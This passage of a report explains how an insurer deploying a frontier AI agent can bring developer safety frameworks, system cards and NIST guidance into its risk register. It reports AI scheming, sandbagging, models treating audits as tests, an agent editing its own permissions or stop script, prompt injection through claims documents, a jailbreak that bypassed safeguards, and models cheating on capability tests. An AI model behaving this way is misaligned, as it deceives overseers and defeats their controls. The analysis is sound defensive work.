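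The most immediately usable document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), in which NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that they "may also apply to deployers".

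The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one. If a fraudster hides instructions in a claims document and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the agent as instructed and classify the event primarily as something other than a control incident. An insurer that adopted these definitions would have to check whether anyone had told the agent to make each strange payment, which is also the first thing to establish when staff suspect scheming.

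Nobody has settled how to divide the work of handling such incidents. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. NIST is further behind the developers on dangerous capabilities. It asked for comments only in late November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task.

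### The Berkeley profiles

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, extends NIST's functions to some of the risks that NIST left out. It covers weapons, manipulation and deception, loss of control, and sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. It also highlights a recommendation in NIST's 2023 framework that, where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. Few deployers are likely to have built this into their procedures.

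Barrett and colleagues wrote mainly for developers. They say an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. For the insurer, this suggests that it should limit the agent's access, check its work, keep a way to shut it down and decide whether to deploy it at all. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities falls to the developer. That could change if the insurer retrained an open-weight model on its own claims, because nobody else would then be able to test the result.

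Deployers can also use the profile to judge developers. Its high-priority steps include setting limits on acceptable risk, having testers try to elicit dangerous capabilities, and reporting risks to downstream users. The insurer could ask its supplier about each step.

The insurer could also put scheming on its register, with an owner, a review date and "unknown" in the software's likelihood field. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them.

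In February 2026, the Berkeley centre added a profile for agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile treats methods built around a single model as inadequate for systems that make decisions and pursue sub-goals by themselves. The profile covers risks such as agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but argues that the proposed controls assume that the condition they are meant to address is absent.

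The objection applies in practice to the insurer's coding agent. If the agent can edit the file that sets its spending limit or the script that shuts it down, that control works only while the agent leaves it alone. The developer can't know whether the agent has this access, but an engineer at the insurer could find out in an afternoon.

### The insurer's agent in GRC software

GRC software turns this guidance into records, deadlines and reminders. The insurer might use it to manage the risk that its coding agent breaks into another company's system to finish a legitimate task.

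**Inventory.** Someone first enters the agent in the inventory of systems. NIST's generative AI profile suggests recording the underlying model, its version, how the firm accesses it, who oversees it and any known issues from incident databases. The insurer would add the agent's two jobs, the systems it can reach and its payment limit. If someone updates the entry when the version changes, the software can prompt a new assessment.

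The software then sends the supplier a questionnaire on topics such as security, data retention and certificates. NIST also suggests checking suppliers against incident databases and asking for contract terms that require notice of serious incidents. The insurer has little bargaining power with a frontier developer, so it will probably receive standard documents and terms. It may get fuller answers from the company that built its claims tool, but that company has no inside knowledge of the model either.

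A common way to score a risk is to rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, for a score between 1 and 25. Each firm defines its own scale. At the insurer, a likelihood of 1 might mean less than once in 20 years, and an impact of 5 might mean a loss that threatens the firm's survival. The risk's owner rates the break-in at 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a score of 10. After the insurer restricts the agent's network access, the owner lowers the likelihood to 1, which gives a residual score of 5. A misdated letter also scores 5, because it is almost certain to happen (5) but barely matters (1). Such ties are one reason the method is poorly suited to catastrophic risk.

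**Control mapping.** The owner links the risk to the controls that reduce it, and the software links each control to the standards that call for it. Many of the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are easy to map because they carry a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. For example, limiting an agent's access to what its task requires has the code PR.AA-05, so an insurer that already restricts its employees' access under that code can extend the same control to the agent. The owner records the developer's misuse filter as an inherited control.

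**Evidence.** Each control needs proof that it is working. For the network restriction, the software can collect the firewall settings every night and send an alert if they change. For the misuse filter, the insurer can attach only a system card or a certificate. The software will show both controls in green, even though the card or certificate may be months old.

Suppose the action log shows that the firewall blocked the agent from reaching a supplier's server. If the insurer has connected its logs to the GRC software, the blocked attempt opens a ticket with an owner and a deadline. The owner has to find out whether an employee asked for the connection, a document contained hidden instructions, or the agent tried it unprompted. In the last case, the attempt would probably count as a near-miss under the October definitions. If the owner writes "blocked by firewall, no loss" and closes the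 ticket, the dashboard will show an event handled efficiently, but the insurer will have missed its best evidence about the agent's behavior.

**Review.** The owner rescores the risk on a fixed date or after an incident or model change. The result then goes to senior management. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft written for NIST, explains how an organisation combines lower-level risk registers into a single enterprise risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the purpose is to express technical risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. The insurer's directors might see one line on AI agents that combines duplicate payments, wrong dates and the break-in.

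### Dangerous capabilities and scheming in control libraries

A GRC product comes with a library of controls, usually taken from published standards. Staff can write their own, but a busy compliance team will mostly work through the supplied controls, so a risk missing from the library can easily go unexamined.

| Source of controls | Dangerous capabilities | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, annex of controls | No control names them | No control names it |
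| NIST's Generative AI Profile | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Not among the 12 risks |
| Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI | Weapons, cyberattacks and emergent abilities | Deception, sandbagging and loss of control |

Commercial products can also leave out detail from the guidance they are based on. The Art of Service's *NIST AI 600-1*, a commercial library, reduces the Generative AI Profile to eight controls and maps each one to equivalents in other standards, which saves work for a firm that has to satisfy several standards. But eight controls are too few to give each of the profile's 12 risks its own control or to preserve its more than 200 suggested actions. A firm could complete all eight without testing how its agent responds to a request about weapons.

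The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, gives its examiners a comparable framework for evaluating how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business. Its 16 components include suppliers, cybersecurity, testing, performance monitoring and a method for sorting agents into risk tiers. None is about dangerous capabilities or scheming, though an examiner could raise either under testing or cybersecurity.

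These omissions are partly reasonable. A control helps a deployer only if the deployer can carry it out, and an insurer can't test whether a model would help to make a pathogen. But it could check whether the developer has published such a test for the version in use, and whether anyone at the insurer has read it. Both checks would fit easily into existing software.

A control with the right name might still not measure much. *Measuring agentic AI risk*, by the compliance vendor Speeki, argues that the evaluation methods most organisations use do not reliably capture deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Speeki has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI's monitoring tests on Astra suggest the same.

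### How well these programmes work

There is little direct evidence that certified firms have fewer or milder AI incidents than others. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and a fair comparison would be difficult because careful firms are more likely to seek certification and firms with good monitoring will find more incidents. A certificate is reasonable evidence that someone at the firm is responsible for AI risk and keeps records, but much weaker evidence about what the firm's AI agents do.

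Another problem with self-assessments is that the people who rate a programme's maturity are often the people who run it. Surveys that ask firms to rate themselves have the same weakness, and a firm that has never checked its action logs for problems may give itself a high mark in good faith.

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on frontier AI risk management and found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that the use of model and system cards was uneven. Listing possible misuse is one of the easiest steps in NIST's profile and needs no access to the model, so a lack of information from developers can't explain why most organisations don't do it systematically.

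A firm can get better evidence about its programme by testing it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills for control incidents. The insurer could plant a fake record of a blocked connection in its action log without telling the risk team, then time how long the record takes to reach someone authorised to stop the agent.

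## Where the two systems match and where translation fails

OpenAI worried that Astra might break into a server to finish a legitimate task, and the insurer restricts its coding agent's network access partly to prevent the same thing. Both companies are managing the same risk, but OpenAI records it as evidence about a capability threshold, while the insurer scores it 5 out of 25. Some terms carry over between the records with little loss, but others only look equivalent, and an insurer that relies on those will misjudge its supplier.

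### Stage by stage

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi and colleagues compared the two systems, as they stood in 2025, one stage at a time.

The two systems differ first in how an organisation finds its risks. ISO 31000 names no particular risks. It describes how to search through possible sources, events and victims, and to note how reliable the information is. A developer's framework starts from a short list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI considers a risk for its list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes sense for a policy built on tests, but it can exclude a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure. The insurer's register has no such requirement, so it can include scheming by an AI model. But even a conscientious search through the insurer's own business would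 probably miss nerve gas, because nothing in claims work brings it to mind.

Under the standards, an organisation next decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how much risk it will accept. In aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Developers mostly describe a capability in words instead of setting a numerical limit, and Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether levels with the same name stand for the same amount of risk. OpenAI's "High" in biology and "High" in cybersecurity could be risks of very different sizes. A risk manager who entered both as 4 out of 5 would be treating them as equal, which OpenAI has not said they are.

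The standards recommend combining several techniques to analyse a risk. Developers rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do, and they are good at deciding when to run them. Microsoft, for example, looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds some. General risk standards rarely include this kind of trigger. The insurer could copy it by checking the action log for blocked connections every week and ordering a full review only when one appears.

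A test score alone does not establish the level of risk, because the chance of an attack also depends on who has access to the model, how well the safeguards work and how well the targets defend themselves.

"Evaluation" and "threat modelling" cause confusion because frontier developers often use them differently from risk managers and security engineers. In ISO's vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the limit set earlier. A manager trained on ISO 31000 who hears that a developer has "completed its evaluations" may think the developer has judged the risk acceptable, when it has only finished testing. Security engineers use "threat modelling" for working out how someone could attack a system, while frontier developers often use it for working out how their system could harm the world. If the insurer asked for its supplier's threat model to learn how the system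 could be attacked, it might instead get a document about pathogens.

Guide 51 also ranks ways to reduce risk. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The frameworks describe AI safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, in far more detail than the standards do. But under Guide 51, a misuse filter is a guard and a system card is information for users, so most of what the insurer can list in its GRC software falls into the two lower-ranked categories.

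### Open problems that involve deployers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, sorts unsolved problems by cause. For some, researchers have not reached a consensus. Others arise because frontier AI does not fit established risk management. For the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. The review offers no solutions, but it lists who should work on each problem, including deployers for several of them.

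| Problem | Cause |
|---|---|
| Anticipating harms that appear only once a model is part of a larger product | Poor fit with established methods |
| Inferring real-world effects from capability tests, especially where several agents interact | No consensus |
| Connecting data on how people use models, and what goes wrong, to earlier risk analyses | Poor fit with established methods |
| Combining tests, usage data and incident reports into one estimate | Poor fit with established methods |
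| Getting firms to monitor models after deployment when monitoring is mostly voluntary | Poor implementation |

More effort by firms like the insurer would resolve only the last of these. A compliance team could follow its standard fully and still have no accepted method for combining a system card with six months of action logs.

The insurer gets frontier AI through a chain of suppliers, and the review also describes the lack of a standard way to list the dependencies in such a chain or to say who is responsible where one company's system meets another's. For example, a developer's monitor might stop a claim after the payment has been sent but before the file has been updated. The monitor worked as designed, the cloud service stayed up and the claims tool correctly reported an error, but nobody is responsible for finishing the claim unless somebody has assigned that responsibility.

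### What each translation loses

GRC software has a place for most of what a developer publishes, provided that staff translate it first.

| In the developer's framework | In the insurer's system | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Supplier risk trigger, an event after which the insurer must reassess a supplier | Dangers for which the developer has no threshold, or has announced no result |
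| Safeguard | Inherited control | The ability to test it, and the fact that it may act against the insurer |
| Safety case | Assurance evidence | The argument, and the conditions under which it holds |
| Framework revision | Supplier change | Whether the developer now accepts more risk |

Whether a trigger fires depends on which thresholds the developer has chosen. If the insurer used Claude and set a trigger for "supplier's model crosses a cyber threshold", the trigger would never fire, because Anthropic's policy has no such threshold. An OpenAI customer with the same trigger would have had to act over Astra. A better trigger would be based on the content of a system card, such as a first report that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws.

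Inherited controls usually protect the firm that lists them, as a data centre's sprinklers protect the insurer's servers. A misuse filter mainly protects other people from the model's users, and to the developer the insurer is one of those users. The filter may therefore refuse to help with a legitimate security repair, and a year without complaints from claims staff is no evidence that it works.

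A safety case applies to a specific setting. If its argument assumes that customers don't let an agent edit its own permissions, and the insurer's engineers have allowed this, the argument no longer covers the insurer. The GRC software will still list the safety case as valid evidence until its expiry date. Copying the assumptions into the register as conditions to check would preserve most of the safety case's value. Even then, Ziosi and colleagues caution in *Open Problems* that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

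Framework revisions are the easiest to mishandle. A normal supplier-change review covers price, data location and whether the service still works. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, but none of those things changed, so a reviewer could have recorded "no impact". The insurer would need to add a question to its form asking whether the developer now allows itself to do something it had previously ruled out.

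### A catastrophe that scores below phishing

The insurer's five-point scales fail in a more basic way. If the risk owner rates a catastrophe caused through the agent at 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, it scores 5. Phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password or a payment, is rated 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. It scores 12, so it goes to the top of the list, with the catastrophe near the bottom.

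Translation fails partly because the scales are too coarse. An event expected every 25 years gets the same likelihood score as one expected every 100,000 years, and the insurer's own ruin gets the same impact score as $10 billion of damage to other people.

Replacing the scores with money removes that problem but leaves a bigger one, which is that the insurer counts only its own losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing $10 billion of harm outside the company. The expected loss to society is $100,000 a year, but the insurer's own expected loss is only $2,000 a year because it can't lose more than the $200 million it is worth. If phishing costs the insurer $100,000 every two years, or $50,000 a year on average, then phishing is 25 times as important as the catastrophe to the insurer but only half as important to society.

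This affects which safeguards the insurer will pay for. Suppose a better way of isolating the agent costs $20,000 a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. It saves society an expected $50,000 a year, but saves the insurer only $1,000. If the insurer's finance director counts only the company's own losses, they will correctly calculate that the measure costs more than it saves and reject it.

If 10,000 deployers each carried this risk, society's expected loss would be $1 billion a year, equal to one $10 billion catastrophe every ten years, but each firm's risk register would show at most $2,000 a year.

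Firms that share a model may also fail together. Suppose the 10,000 firms fall into 100 groups, and all the firms in a group have the same weakness and fail at once. The average loss is still $1 billion a year, but it now comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. Reinsurers could perhaps cover a $10 billion loss once a decade, but not a $1 trillion loss, and no smaller disasters would come first as a warning.

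Nobody knows the real probability for an insurer's agent, and it could be many times higher or lower than 1 in 100,000. Whatever the probability, if the outside harm is $10 billion and the insurer has $200 million to lose, society's expected loss is 50 times the insurer's.

### A limit that nothing can offset

One possible fix is to take catastrophic risk out of the ranking and give it a separate limit that no business benefit can override. This departs from some established practice. *Open Problems* describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. Under it, the insurer could use a cut in its phishing losses to justify giving the agent more access. But the agent would endanger different people from those who would gain from less phishing, so a separate limit makes sense.

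Ziosi and colleagues cite numerical limits from the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The insurer's assumed 1 in 100,000 falls between the two, in the range where an operator must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Because a catastrophe is much worse than a single death, the insurer might set its limit at 1 in a million. The agent would then exceed the limit, and the insurer would have to improve its controls or switch the agent off.

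The insurer cannot tell an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million. Even if 10,000 firms each ran the higher risk, the first disaster would take ten years on average to occur. An owner under pressure to keep the agent running could record the lower figure, and no auditor could prove it wrong.

It is better to base the limit on conditions that an engineer can check. For example, the insurer could require that the agent be unable to change its own permissions, and stop the agent if a test shows that it can. Such a rule doesn't prove that the risk is low, but compliance is hard to fake, and excellent annual results in claims processing would not excuse a breach.

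Limits set firm by firm cannot control the total risk. Even if all 10,000 firms met an annual limit of 1 in a million, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be about 1 in 100 each year. Only an organization that can see many deployers at once, such as a developer, a large cloud company or a regulator, could decide whether that is acceptable.

### When a safety decision arrives as an outage

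Decisions to restrict a model for safety or security reasons translate much better, because they interrupt the customer's supply, and firms have planned for supply interruptions for decades.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government export control order covering both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

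Customers of cloud resellers also lost access. AWS told its customers in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown, which tracks outages, labelled the event "minor". An insurer that bought Fable through AWS's Bedrock would have learned of the government's decision on a Friday evening, with two companies, Anthropic and AWS, between it and the government.

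According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, and reported that all eight it tested had reproduced the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also complained that the government's letter had given no details of the security concern.

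Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that security and technology companies were frustrated, some of which had been using Mythos to find flaws in software. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that broad restrictions could split teams that depend on non-US staff and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Even a ban limited to foreign nationals would therefore have forced a firm like the insurer to work out which of its engineers could legally supervise the agent.

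The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension, but customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait longer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. A second supplier might not have solved the problem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

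The order was a mild test for most firms because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to an older model. The same order against a model that had run the insurer's claims for a year would have been far worse, affecting about 63,000 tasks over 19 days at 3,300 tasks a day.

A continuity manager can plan for this without knowing anything about jailbreaks. The usual questions are how long the insurer can manage without the service, what will replace it and who decides to switch. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, writing for the consultancy Gartner, advised firms to choose replacements according to the risk of each workload and not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to another of its models. The insurer might let a weaker model summarise documents but not draft payments.

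Even here, the match is incomplete. A normal outage ends when the service comes back, but Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, so the insurer's coding agent might have done part of a repair with one model and the rest with another. A sensible continuity plan would include retesting the agent before it resumed work.

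The reason for an outage can also matter. If the outage follows a dispute over who may use a model, the insurer can keep the model's earlier work. If a developer withdrew a model for hiding flaws in the code it wrote, the insurer would have to recheck every repair, and a ticket marked only "service unavailable" would not prompt anyone to do that.

Anthropic is drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the insurer's risk manager would recognise the approach. Two of its four criteria cover how much extra capability a jailbreak gives an attacker and for how many kinds of task, which together resemble severity. The other two cover how easily someone can find the jailbreak and how easily they can turn it into an attack, which resemble likelihood. The Amazon technique would score low on extra capability if Anthropic's tests were right. The proposed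 scheme does not estimate deaths or dollars, but it would give developers, governments and customers a common way to discuss whether a finding justifies switching off a model.

### Whose job is it?

The case for leaving catastrophic risk to developers is that deployers are poorly placed to assess it. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues report that audits based only on a model's outputs tend to miss risks and are not enough for a rigorous safety assessment. Deeper tests may need access to training data or the model's internal workings, which developers guard closely. Only a few well-funded organisations have the expertise and computing power to run them. It would also be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, for 10,000 firms to test separately whether a model can help make nerve gas. On this view, an insurer's own "catastrophic risk assessment" reassures its directors without making anybody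 safer.

The opposing argument is that developers can't see how an insurer uses their models. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks focus on capabilities and cover the context of use, and what a system allows a model to do, less systematically. The same model is far more dangerous with an administrator's password and an open internet connection than with read-only access to claims files. The insurer's own employees grant that access, so the developer's system card can't show which of them did. The insurer also controls its own backups, firewall and patches, which protect it against attackers who use another developer's model.

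Most of this disagreement disappears if, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, developers test for dangerous capabilities and deployers control what the agent can access.

It is hard to assess how a particular model will behave with a particular firm's tools. The developer tests the model with the developer's tools, and the insurer tests whether its own tools work. Neither may test whether the model could do something unexpected with the insurer's payment system and passwords. After an accident, each could truthfully say that the other had the missing information.

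Either side can also use the argument to save money. A developer that stresses its customers' responsibility can spend less on safeguards, and a deployer that trusts its supplier can skip the $20,000 for isolating its agent. The case for relying on developers is convincing for testing, but it is a much weaker reason for an insurer to do nothing, because an insurer can restrict an agent's access without understanding biology or the model's internals. Developers could make the division workable by stating the conditions their safety arguments depend on, much as a lift displays its maximum load.

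### A register entry for the insurer

The entry below applies these ideas to the insurer's agent. It has no score, because any score would mean ranking the risk against phishing again. It relies on the insurer stopping the agent if a condition fails, which is credible only if the insurer can work without it. The fallback plan for a supplier outage therefore helps here too, because a firm that has practised working without its model can switch it off. The names, dates and figures are invented.

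| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R-041. The claims and coding agent causes, or helps someone cause, catastrophic harm outside the company |
| Possible routes | An attacker takes over the agent with a stolen login or instructions hidden in a claims document. The agent attacks another system, unprompted, to finish a task |
| Owner | Chief operating officer. Deputy: head of IT security |
| System | Inventory item 7. Hosted frontier model, bought through a cloud reseller. Two jobs, 100,000 tasks a month. IT records the exact model version |
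| Harm to others | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Planning figure: $10 billion |
| Harm to the company | Up to $200 million |
| Likelihood | Unknown. Planning figure of 1 in 100,000 a year, only for comparing the value of controls |
| Score | None. The board sees this risk on its own line |
| Limit | The agent runs only while it can connect solely to approved addresses; cannot change its own permissions, payment limit, logs or stop script; has someone on call who can stop it within 15 minutes; and uses a model version for which the developer has published dangerous-capability tests that IT security has read. No business benefit offsets a failed condition |
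| Own controls and evidence | Network restrictions (settings collected nightly). Separate permissions for claims and code (tested monthly). Human approval for payments over $10,000 (sampled weekly). Stop procedure (drill every quarter) |
| Inherited controls and evidence | Refusal training, misuse filter and account monitoring. Evidence: system card, last read 1 December 2026. The company has not verified their effectiveness |
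| Assumptions to check | Any conditions that the developer's safety case or system card places on customers, copied here with the date of the last check |
| Supplier triggers | New model version. Change to the framework, system card, safeguards or data retention. Suspension or restricted access. Serious incident involving the model at any company |
| Response to a trigger | Reassess within five working days. Stop the agent immediately if a condition of the limit fails. Retest it before restarting |
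| Warning signs | Blocked connections, unexplained use of tools, or log entries that don't match what happened. IT security must find out whether anyone instructed the agent before closing the ticket. "No loss" is not a sufficient reason |
| Notification | Developer, reseller and regulators, as the incident plan sets out |
| Fallback | A tested model from a second supplier summarises documents. Staff decide claims and draft payments. Staff make urgent security repairs, and other code waits. The agent must not switch automatically to a model that the company has not tested |
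| Residual risk | Unknown. It includes scheming that nobody detects and failures of the developer's safeguards. Misuse by the developer's other customers is outside this entry, and the company cannot control it |
| Decision | The board's risk committee permits use until the next review and records its reasons |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier after a trigger, a warning sign or a failed drill |

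## What a deployer can learn about dangerous capabilities

The register entry lets the insurer's agent run on a model version only after IT security has read that version's published dangerous-capability tests. The insurer could also run its own tests or monitor daily use for dangerous requests, but it will learn the most about what the model can do from the published tests. A customer's own tests mostly measure the safeguards, and ordinary claims work rarely uses a dangerous capability.

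### Reading a system card

Suppose the agent runs on Astra. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), IT security would find separate results for biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the High level concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. On a test of 156 questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, Astra got 48 per cent right. OpenAI had set the bar at 36 per cent, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 scientists with PhDs. The Critical level concerns an expert who wants to make a new pathogen, and Astra fell short on all four current tests for it. In one, it scored 0.42 against a bar of 0.75 when predicting how well three bat coronaviruses could enter mammalian cells.

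A reader could reasonably conclude that Astra might help a beginner, but the tests have not shown that it could help an expert design something new. The bars deserve less trust than the scores. To set them for the three newest Critical tests, OpenAI relied heavily on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this is difficult to do.

OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the most useful figures for the insurer are how long Astra took to build an attack. It took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. If a model can find an unknown flaw and build an attack on it in under two days, a month is too long for the insurer to leave a known flaw unpatched.

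The card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security lab that gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra broke the hardened browser and operating system. The results could both be right if the targets or the time allowed differed, but OpenAI doesn't name its targets, so a customer can't compare them with Irregular's.

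SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, found that a version of Astra without refusal training could reproduce biological AI models from published papers at 83 per cent of their original performance. Sol reached 69 per cent. SecureBio also recorded the first full-mark answer on its test of evading biosecurity screening, but its experts were unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

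OpenAI withholds product names, configurations and the details of attacks because some systems may still be unpatched. It also withholds its biological attack scenarios and any part of its Safeguards Report that might help an attacker. These are good reasons, but without the details the insurer can't tell whether its own software is affected. Irregular found a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. If the insurer keeps its claims in that database, it will probably learn of the flaw only when the vendor releases a fix.

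### How far to trust the results

Anthropic publishes similar material on Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what number would have changed it. A deployer can therefore see the scores rise from one card to the next without knowing how close they are to the threshold.

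A deployer can check the developer's judgement against outside estimates. METR, for example, estimated that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automated research.

Low scores need more caution than high ones, because a model that recognises a capability test could choose to do badly on it but can't fake a working exploit. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Anthropic's automated audits examined conduct rather than skill, but 43 per cent of those on Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those on Opus 5.5 showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. *Anthropic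 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Changes after release

OpenAI puts a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. Six days after release, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. If an insurer had recorded the original scores as evidence that Astra could read medical claims, it would have needed to replace them within three weeks.

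Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a changelog too, with entries dated two days after release. Most are trivial, such as a switch to American spelling, but one concerns the description of a safeguard. Someone at the insurer would have to read the whole list to find it.

These logs record changes to a document, so the safeguards can change without a new log entry. OpenAI also expects its thresholds for acting against accounts to keep changing. The insurer should save a dated copy of the card with its register entry and treat the card's description of the safeguards as accurate only for that date.

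### Why the insurer's own tests mislead

If a deployer tests an agent by asking it for something dangerous, a refusal mostly reflects the safeguards, which can hide a great deal of ability. OpenAI measured how often Astra would write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows an attacker can use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 per cent with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue. On the same tasks, the insurer would see about the lower rate because it uses Astra with the standard safeguards.

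A change in the success rate can mislead a deployer even more than the rate itself. Sol completed 5 per cent of these tasks with the standard safeguards. An insurer that ran the test before and after moving from Sol to Astra would have seen the rate fall by half and might have recorded the new model as less dangerous, even though Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical.

In Daybreak Blue, Sol completed 90 per cent of the same tasks, almost as many as Astra, so the test barely separates the two models. They differed more on a harder test, in which OpenAI gave both models 22 targets that resembled parts of its internal systems. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one.

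Elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give, takes expertise, equipment and time. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. For the browser attack, OpenAI gave Astra the source code, debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the problem). A compliance officer who types a question into the claims agent does not test what the model could do with such resources.

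For several biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, but this made little difference. The helpful-only model scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, close to the normal version's 0.42, and did slightly worse than the normal version at predicting how mutations change a protein. The model was limited mainly by its ability in these tasks, but mostly by the safeguards in writing exploits. The insurer can't get a helpful-only version, so it couldn't tell which of the two was limiting the model.

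A careless tester can also overestimate a model. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw it recalled from its training data. OpenAI had worried about this kind of leak. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, early versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI caught this by reading transcripts, which requires reviewers who know what cheating would look like in that field.

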